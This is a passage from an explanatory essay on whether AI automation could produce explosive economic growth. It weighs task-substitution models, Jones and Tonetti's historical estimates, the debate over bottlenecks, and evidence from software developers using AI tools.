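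That explanation is reasonable, but it assumes that the missing skills already exist. The table shows how fast capable robots could spread once they were invented, but doesn't estimate when that would happen. Binder does consider a case in which people still had to do one task in 20. Production could then grow 20-fold before it ran out of workers, provided that everyone else could retrain for the remaining task. With output doubling every year, that would take a little over four years, and Binder thinks we would "probably" have automated the remaining task by then. If automating it took 15 years instead, output would still reach 20 times today's level, but would then stall for a decade.

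### Why the hardest tasks decide the path

How long AI research would take to supply every missing skill depends on how much harder the last tasks are than the first. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, model this by ranking tasks by complexity, which they prefer to measure by how much computation a machine needs to do them. In their model, machines take over increasingly complex tasks as computing power grows. Machines eventually do everything if there is a limit to how complex human tasks can be, but otherwise some tasks always remain.

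A made-up example shows why it is hard to tell which case we are in. Suppose each tenfold increase in computing automates half of the remaining tasks if there is no limit, and a quarter of the original tasks if there is one.

| Tenfold increases in computing | Tasks left, no limit | Tasks left, with a limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 75% |
| 2 | 25% | 50% |
| 3 | 13% | 25% |
| 4 | 6% | 0% |

For the first three steps, the economy that never fully automates is more automated than the one that does. Rapid AI progress in mathematics and programming is therefore poor evidence that nursing and wiring will soon be automated too.

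Korinek and Suh expect a limit because the human brain can do only a finite amount of computation. This is a good reason to think a machine could eventually do what a brain does. But the limit concerns the computation needed to *run* the right software, and finding that software could take much longer. A brain also has a body and years of experience using it.

In one of their scenarios, which closely resembles the arrival of research-capable AI without the other skills, AI quickly automates a large share of work, perhaps most cognitive jobs, but a long tail of harder tasks remains. Wages in the simulation collapse at first because there are too many people for the remaining tasks. As machines accumulate, labor becomes scarce relative to machines again, and wages rise with output. In two other scenarios, machines can do every task within 20 years in one and five in the other, and the economy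 grows roughly ten times as fast as under business as usual.

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) describes a computer model of AI and the economy that also links automation to computing power. In the model, automation starts to rise once computing power, adjusted for better software, passes a threshold. Each further tenfold increase automates the same number of additional tasks until none are left. For example, if 10% of tasks are automated at the start and automating the rest takes 10,000 times as much computing power, each tenfold increase automates another 22.5% of all tasks. If adjusted computing power tripled every year, full automation would take between eight and nine years.

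GATE produces very fast growth long before that. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report growth above 20% a year with only 30% of tasks automated, and above 30% a year with between 50% and 70% automated. When they added cautious investors, underinvestment in research and workers who could not change jobs, growth was still 12% with 40% of tasks automated. But growth this fast lasts only if more tasks keep being automated. By the formula used earlier, with GATE's value for σ of about 0.6, unlimited machine work on 30% of tasks would raise output to about two and a half times its starting level. An economy growing at 20% a year would reach that level in five years.

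Epoch AI's GATE model can't show whether research would supply the missing skills, because it assumes that enough computing power can automate any task. It doesn't distinguish manual from cognitive work or include the cost of collecting data in the physical world, and its AI workers need no robots. Epoch AI acknowledges these limitations, as well as omissions that make the model too conservative, such as technological progress outside AI. Potlogea and Ho think the model's default forecast of 23% growth in 2027 is extremely unlikely.

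Erdil and Besiroglu accept that hard physical tasks could slow automation, and call this one of the more compelling objections to explosive growth. If output rose 10,000-fold at an even pace over 80 years, it would grow only about 12% a year. They reply that the rise would be uneven, because the last tasks to be automated are worth the most. Automating each one removes a bottleneck and moves people to the few tasks that still need them.

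Suppose machines take over 2.5% of the original tasks each year, and so do all work after 40 years, which is about the slowest pace that Erdil and Besiroglu find plausible. If σ = 0.5, workers can change jobs freely and there is no shortage of machines, output grows by 5% in the first year and by 11% in the year after the halfway point. Growth passes 30% only after 32 years, when people do only the last fifth of the tasks. If that last fifth includes the tasks that require dexterity and dealing with people, explosive growth won't come until machines acquire those skills.

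This pattern depends on a limit to how hard tasks get. If machines instead automate a constant share of the remaining tasks each year, as in Korinek and Suh's business-as-usual scenario, growth stays steady, without a late surge.

### Clancy's small obstacles and Besiroglu's replies

In *The Great Inflection?*, Clancy debated these questions with Tamay Besiroglu, Erdil's co-author. They defined explosive growth as at least ten times the past century's rate for at least a decade, and assumed that AI could do most or all human tasks. Besiroglu put the chance of explosive growth at 65%, and Clancy put it at 10% to 20%.

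Clancy expects "a billion little bottlenecks". Robots may be hard to build for one industry, while another may lack a raw material or training data. Crops take time to grow and diseases take time to progress. Licensing laws protect both plumbers and doctors from competition. Some AI would also be wasted on contests that leave nobody better off, such as advertisers competing for one another's customers. Clancy does not think any one of these obstacles could prevent explosive growth, but thinks that together they probably would.

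If each of ten obstacles had an independent 10% chance of lasting for decades, there would be a 65% chance that at least one did. But a lasting obstacle would do much harm only if it affected something essential, and the chances are not really independent. Erdil and Besiroglu warn against treating the obstacles as separate chances of failure, because several of them matter only if tasks are very poor substitutes for one another.

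Besiroglu answered several of Clancy's points. He argued that engineers could launch dozens of different rocket designs at once, instead of launching one, watching it explode and spending a year on the next. Researchers could learn more from better-planned experiments and replace some experiments with simulations. A raw material would be a serious obstacle only if it were vital, had no substitute and could not be produced in much larger quantities. Above all, bottlenecks would be expensive, so investors would pay to remove them. Clancy considered much of this speculative and replied that investors have always had good reasons to automate expensive work, yet growth has not accelerated as a result.

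Besiroglu and Clancy agreed that explosive growth would probably require automation either to speed up greatly or to reach every task. They disagreed about what automation needs. Besiroglu argued that, in the past, engineers had to design a new machine for each small part of production and then reorganize the factory around it. He expects computing power to replace much of that ingenuity, so that one general AI could take over many tasks at once. Clancy expects the obstacles to automation to differ so much that people and machines will have to overcome them one by one.

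Events since 2023 have given some support to both Besiroglu and Clancy. General-purpose language models now lead some tests of robot control, as Besiroglu's view would suggest, and improving one model can improve performance on many physical tasks at once. In Clancy's favor, a better model would not shorten rentosertib's trial. A robot that learned to wire kitchens and could then fix pipes and roofs without further training would be strong evidence for Besiroglu. Clancy's forecast would be much more plausible if each trade needed its own data, tools and license.

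## What the record shows about unautomated tasks

US income per person has grown by about 2% a year since 1870. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), summarizing Jones's essay, notes that electric light, the combustion engine, antibiotics and the internet all arrived in that time without changing the long-run rate. People can now use 100 million times as many transistors on a desktop computer as they could in the 1970s, but Jones points out that we are not 100 million times more productive. Somebody still has to decide which matrix to invert, even though a computer can do the inversion almost instantly.

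Jones thinks unautomated tasks have held output back. He also thinks growth might have slowed without all these inventions. Steady growth fits either account, so it doesn't show how much the unautomated tasks matter. To find that out, we need to know how much work machines have taken over and how easily more of one task makes up for less of another.

### Seventy years of automation

Jones and Tonetti have tried to estimate this for the United States. They revised their paper several times in 2026. Unless another version is named, the figures here come from the March draft, which they call preliminary. They use official data on private business from 1950 to 2023, and data on farming and four industries.

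Technology in private business, measured by TFP, improved by 1.2% a year over the period. Jones and Tonetti wanted to know how much of this came from automation. In their model, a company replaces a worker once a machine becomes slightly cheaper, so at first the switch saves almost nothing. The gain comes later, because the machine keeps improving much faster than the worker would have. They estimate the size of that gain in four steps:

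1. Labor productivity, adjusted for changes in labor's share of income, grew by 2.3% a year.
2. By the earlier formula, *x*/(1 − σ), automation at the estimated pace of 1.7% of the remaining human tasks a year contributes about 2.4% a year if σ is 0.3.
3. That leaves roughly −0.1% a year for people getting better at individual tasks and for everything else, such as better products.
4. Better machines must therefore explain all the growth in technology. Since capital earned about 35% of income, machines must have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did.

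People hardly improved in the official data, which already subtract the effect of better education. Jones and Tonetti compare a graduate today with a graduate in 1950, each writing an essay without a computer. Today's graduate would probably not be much better at it.

Jones and Tonetti then imagine that machines took over no new tasks after 1950 but kept improving just as fast at the tasks they already did. An office whose machines could add but not type would now have much better calculators but would still need typists. They calculate that private business would have lost at least 87% of its growth in technology. Technology became about 2.4 times as good between 1950 and 2023, but without further automation it would have improved by only about 12%.

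The loss is so large because the automated tasks would have become extremely cheap. Capital's share of income would have fallen almost to zero instead of rising to 42%, and making those tasks even cheaper would have added little to output.

The losses are smaller in individual industries. If automation had been frozen in 1987, car makers would have lost 57% of their growth in technology, retailers and software publishers 50%, and computer makers 20%. These losses are smaller partly because a later freeze leaves less time for them to build up. Farming would have lost only 28% even with a freeze in 1950, partly because capital earns more than half of farm income, so better machines would have stayed important for longer.

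The model assumes from the start that σ is below 1, so none of this tests whether unautomated tasks hold back output. The 87% is an estimate of how much they held output back, if σ is 0.3 and machines took over tasks at the assumed pace.

### A history written by ChatGPT

Nobody keeps statistics on the share of tasks that machines perform, so Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list 100 or more essential tasks in a sector and estimate how far machines had taken over each one in each decade. Its estimates of machines' share of tasks in private business averaged about a third in 1950 and 81% in 2023.

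Jones and Tonetti told ChatGPT to list only tasks that had existed throughout the period, so the list leaves out work that machines created, such as repairing computers. They treat new kinds of work as new ways of doing old tasks. This keeps the model simple, but counting new human work separately might show slower automation.

The result depends heavily on the pace of automation. If machines had reached 64% of tasks in 2023 instead of 81%, they would have taken over the remaining tasks about half as fast. When Jones and Tonetti halved this rate, the machines' minimum lead over people fell from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. They give no figure for the growth lost in that case, but a lead of 0.1 points could account for no more than 3% or 4% of the growth in technology. Changing σ makes less difference. With σ at 0.1, freezing automation still removes at least 57% of the growth, and with σ at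 0.5 it removes 134%, meaning technology would have got worse.

So the 87% depends heavily on ChatGPT's estimates, which could easily be wrong by enough to matter. It is hard to say, for example, what fraction of "managing a factory" machines did in 1967. Jones and Tonetti plan to repeat the exercise many times to see how much the answers vary, but repetition would not reveal an error that ChatGPT makes every time.

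### The shrinking income of computers

The share of US business income that goes to the owners of computers rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% during the boom of the late 1990s. It then fell to about 3.0%, even though computing power soared. Computers became so cheap that businesses spent a smaller share of their income on them, as one would expect if σ is below 1.

But we can't infer from this how far below 1 σ is. Suppose that the use of computing grew a thousandfold relative to total output after 2000. If computers had kept doing exactly the same tasks, a fall in their share from 4.3% to 3.0% would imply a σ of about 0.95. With a σ of 0.3, their share would have fallen to a ten-millionth of its old level. But computers also took over new tasks, which raised their income while falling prices reduced it. A σ of 0.3 therefore also fits the data if these two effects nearly canceled out.

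When 3% of income goes to computers, unlimited computing for the tasks they already do would raise output by about 1.3% if σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, is 0.3, but by almost 80% if σ is 0.95.

The decline in computers' share of income may also be ending. In 2025, the major AI companies committed roughly $300 billion to capital investment, including semiconductors and power, according to the New York Fed's blog, Liberty Street Economics (2026). They presumably expect a return on it. If the share rises again, AI may be taking over new tasks, or σ may be higher than Jones and Tonetti assume.

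### Estimates of σ

Most estimates of substitution measure how easily companies replace labor with capital, whereas σ measures how easily one task substitutes for another. If supermarket wages rise, a chain might install self-service checkouts, so that machines take over a task. Or the staffed deli counter might become expensive, leading shoppers to buy more packaged food instead. The elasticity between capital and labor includes both responses, while σ includes only the second.

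Since companies can respond in both ways, the elasticity between capital and labor should be at least as high as σ. Jones and Tonetti use this to defend setting σ at 0.3. Sebastian Gechert and colleagues reviewed many earlier estimates of the capital-labor elasticity and found an average of 0.3. Alwyn Young finds about 0.4 to 0.5, and Ezra Oberfield and Devesh Raval find 0.5 to 0.7. The range of 0.45 to 0.87 that Erdil and Besiroglu cite also concerns capital and labor. If these estimates are upper limits, they are all compatible with a σ of 0.3 or less, but they don't show that σ is that low. An estimate from a period too short for companies to automate much could be close to σ itself.

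Software development provides a more direct estimate. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, put the elasticity between AI's output and human effort at 0.25. This is close to the value Jones and Tonetti assume, but the estimate covers only one industry.

Barnett instead used the sudden move to remote work during the pandemic. *Comment on Barnett 2025* explains that he assumed the tasks people can do remotely are largely the ones AI can automate. He suggested an elasticity of substitution between remote and other tasks of 0.5 on pessimistic assumptions and 10 on optimistic ones. The comment criticizes both the theory and the data. One problem is that moving a class online only changes where the teacher works, which doesn't show that more online teaching could make up for a shortage of nurses.

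The next table applies these values to the earlier example in which machines do a third of the economy's work in unlimited amounts and nobody moves to the remaining tasks.

| Elasticity between | Estimate | Output would rise to |
|---|---|---|
| AI output and human effort in software | 0.25 | 1.1 times its level |
| Capital and labor, average of many studies | 0.3 | 1.2 times |
| Capital and labor, other estimates | 0.4 to 0.87 | 1.3 to 15 times |
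| Remote and other tasks | 0.5 to 10 | 1.5 times to no limit |

The high estimates probably overstate σ, because an elasticity between capital and labor is higher than σ if companies had time to automate. Most of the evidence therefore favors a σ well below 1, which would make unautomated tasks matter a lot. But a σ of 0.3 has quite different implications from a σ of 0.5, and nobody has measured σ across the whole economy well enough to choose between them.

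### Two simulations of the future

Jones and Tonetti's two simulations use a model in which some output pays for research, research improves machines, and better machines take over more tasks, including research tasks. In the slow simulation, based on private business, growth in income per person rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075. In the fast one, based on the computer industry, growth can explode around 2060.

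The simulations' results differ because of a number called Φ. If total output rises by 1%, the additional research and automation eventually raise output per person by Φ percent. Growth explodes if Φ is above 1, much as it did when *a* + *r* was above 1 in the simpler model. Φ is 0.95 in the first simulation and 2.06 in the second.

Jones and Tonetti also give a rough formula for Φ:

Φ ≈ (0.5% + *x*/(1 − σ)) / 3%,

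where 0.5% is how much people improve at their tasks each year, which is a guess, and 3% is the initial growth of total output. With σ at 0.3, Φ reaches 1 when machines take over 1.75% of the remaining human tasks a year. The estimate for private business is 1.7%, so the slow simulation is only just on the slow side of the line. In the fast one, the rate is about 4%.

Crossing the threshold would make little difference for decades, because growth accelerates very slowly when Φ is close to 1. In the slow simulation, growth eventually approaches 19% a year if the workforce keeps growing by 1% a year, but too slowly to have much effect this century. An explosion in growth within most readers' lifetimes would require a pace of automation much closer to the computer industry's.

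The fast simulation shows how an economy would develop if all machines improved like computers, and even then the explosion takes 40 years. It shouldn't be read as a forecast for 2060 either, because it starts in 2020 with growth of 4.2% a year, about twice the normal US rate.

Later versions have changed the numbers without changing this conclusion. In February 2026, Jones's slides put income per person in 2060 at 19% above its earlier trend in the slow case. That figure was 13% in the March draft and about 15% in Jones's May slides. The May slides also raised projected growth in 2040 in the fast case from just under 10% to 13%.

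The estimate of automation's past contribution has been less stable. Jones and Tonetti attributed around half of past growth to automation in a February talk, according to Balsinde (2026), in *Past Automation and Future AI*. The February figure may refer to all economic growth, whereas the 87% covers only growth in technology, so the two aren't strictly comparable. In January, Jones and Tonetti had also put the machines' lead over people at 5 points a year or more.

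### Whether AI will break the pattern

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) report in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* that experts disagree more about what highly capable AI would do to the economy than about how quickly AI will improve. Jones and Tonetti's critics mostly argue that past data are a poor guide to AI's economic effects.

*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) argues that Jones and Tonetti's model has nothing particularly "AI" about it, and that an economist would have recognized its parts ten years ago. Jones and Tonetti estimate how research and automation work using data from decades in which machines could not reason, so their estimates may miss new effects of AI. For example, AI might help scientists find and combine earlier results, making research more productive than it has ever been.

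The essay also suggests several changes to the model, such as letting companies direct research at the tasks that hold output back. Currently, a new idea improves machines by the same proportion at every task, so companies can't focus on robot electricians when electricians become scarce. This is a fair criticism, and the change would probably speed up automation. But Clancy's reply to Besiroglu applies here too. Companies have always had a reason to automate expensive work, so the historical rate of 1.7% a year already reflects their efforts.

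The essay also suggests adding "digital workers" that companies can accumulate through investment. This would change the model less than it seems to, because its machines can already fully replace people at any task they are good enough to do. Digital workers would speed up growth only if they could do more tasks, or improved faster, than the model's existing machines. The essay acknowledges that such changes are far easier to suggest than to model.

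Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) disagrees with Jones and Tonetti mainly about timing. Bayesian Investor describes a version of their paper with σ at 0.2, but argues that σ stops mattering once people no longer do the tasks that limit output. He expects robots to match a typical person at general work around the end of this decade, and growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. Most of Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, before AI could have had much effect.

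For Bayesian Investor's forecast to come true, automation would have to speed up about fifteenfold. If people now do 19% of tasks and that share is to fall to 1% in ten years, machines must take over about a quarter of the remaining human tasks every year, compared with 1.7% in the past. With σ at 0.3 and enough machines, the economy would then grow by more than 40% a year. The model is therefore compatible with the forecast, and the dispute is over whether automation could speed up that much.

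Bayesian Investor argues that because AI has quickly caught up with people at cognitive tasks, it will do the same at physical ones. Recent progress in robot control gives this some support. But even good robot software wouldn't show that machines could take over wiring, nursing and teaching at a similar pace.

Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argue that AI will make it much easier for companies to replace labor with capital, according to *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, which notes that most past estimates suggest otherwise. Trammell and Patel could be right without σ changing. If a robot can replace a nurse, hospitals can easily substitute capital for labor, but more haircuts still won't make up for a lack of nursing.

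Jones and Tonetti respond to such criticism mainly with their fast simulation, which they include because AI might break with the past. They regard their two simulations as extremes and expect the future to be a mixture of the two. This answers the charge that they simply extend old trends, but not the claim that automation could become much faster than it has ever been in the computer industry.

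Jones also gives examples of how long the last parts of a job can take to automate. Self-driving cars are still spreading more than 20 years after DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held its 2005 race for them. In 2016, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said we should stop training radiologists, but there are now more of them and they earn more, because their job involves more than reading scans. Both examples began with specialized AI that could do only one thing, so they are weaker evidence about an AI that can learn most of a job at once.

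### Programmers who use AI

Programming is the best place to look for early evidence because AI has taken over more of it than of almost any other job. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling each engineer's output within a year. The company measured output by the number of proposed code changes, called pull requests, that it accepted. Developers could use commercial AI tools without limit.

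The company nearly reached its goal ten months later, in April 2026. By then, it attributed about 90% of its pull requests to AI, up from almost none two years earlier. He and colleagues compared the output of 802 developers before and after they started using AI, relative to coworkers whose use hadn't changed. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and kept rising with use. With strict controls for other changes at the company, the gain was about 50%, so AI may not explain the whole doubling.

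The additional pull requests were larger than before, and more of them added features or fixed bugs, which suggests that developers weren't just splitting their work into smaller pieces. Additional working days accounted for at most a fifth of the gain. The researchers still regard the results as an upper bound for other companies, because conditions at this one were so favorable. Developers gained most in newer parts of the code and hardly at all in old ones.

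Human review was the task that might have delayed this work, since another developer normally checks a change before the company accepts it. The number of pull requests per reviewer doubled. The company coped by having software do more of the reviewing, and human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise.

This is a small example of a bottleneck easing. A model in which people had to review every change as carefully as before would have predicted a much smaller gain. But careless review may cause problems that take years to appear, such as code that nobody at the company understands.

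The study by He and colleagues tracks work only as far as pull requests, but customers care about finished software. Demirer and colleagues tracked the work of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, through to the release of new versions. They matched each developer who adopted AI with a similarly active one from a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools, from those that complete a line of code to agents that work alone.

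| Measure of output | Level with AI, compared with 1 before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Saved sets of changes ("commits") | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Commits, the usual measure of coding activity, rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. The two studies are consistent, since both find large gains in pull requests. Demirer and colleagues attribute the drop in gains after that stage to work that people still do, such as reviewing changes and launching products. They derive their elasticity of 0.25 from the size of that drop.

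That interpretation is plausible, but releases vary in size. If AI lets a team put twice as many features into each monthly release, its output doubles while its number of releases stays the same. Lines of code can instead overstate output, because AI may use a hundred lines where a person would use twenty. The true gain in useful software could therefore be well above 30%, and the true elasticity higher than 0.25.

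### Delays and weak demand

People may also not want much more software. Demirer and colleagues found more new apps across four large marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's app stores, but no increase in the total use of new apps in their first three months. A growing share of new apps failed to attract even a modest audience. MIT Sloan likewise reports that downloads and user reviews did not rise along with releases.

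Demirer and colleagues suggest that the additional apps may be bad or that users may take time to discover them. People may also already have about as many apps as they want, so that a good new one mostly takes users from an old one. In that case, even machines that reviewed and launched software perfectly would add little to its total use. Weak demand can therefore produce the same low σ as a shortage of human work. The falling income share of computers may likewise reflect how little people value additional computing for familiar purposes, whether or not programmers are scarce.

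Slow adoption is another possibility. The developers He and colleagues studied gained far more after months of use than at the start, and most companies are only beginning to reorganize their work around AI. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* notes that earlier technologies took years or decades to appear in economic data because businesses had to adapt first. In Senate testimony, Rinehart (2026) cites the economist Paul David's description of factory electrification as "long-delayed and far from automatic". The data on programmers are also already old by AI standards, since He and colleagues stopped collecting theirs in April 2026.

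The gains may already be appearing in national statistics. Ma (2026), in *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*, reports the view that US productivity growth doubled in 2025 as companies began to benefit from earlier investments. The argument relies on the productivity J-curve, in which measured productivity first falls while companies spend time and money training staff and changing how they work, and the benefits come later. But productivity growth varies a lot from year to year for reasons unrelated to AI, so one good year is weak evidence.

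These explanations have different implications. If slow adoption is the main problem, releases should catch up with coding as companies reorganize, even if AI gets no better. If human work is the bottleneck, the gap should last until AI can take over reviewing and launching, and pay should rise for people who are good at those tasks. If demand is weak, releases could catch up while the use of software stays flat and its price falls.
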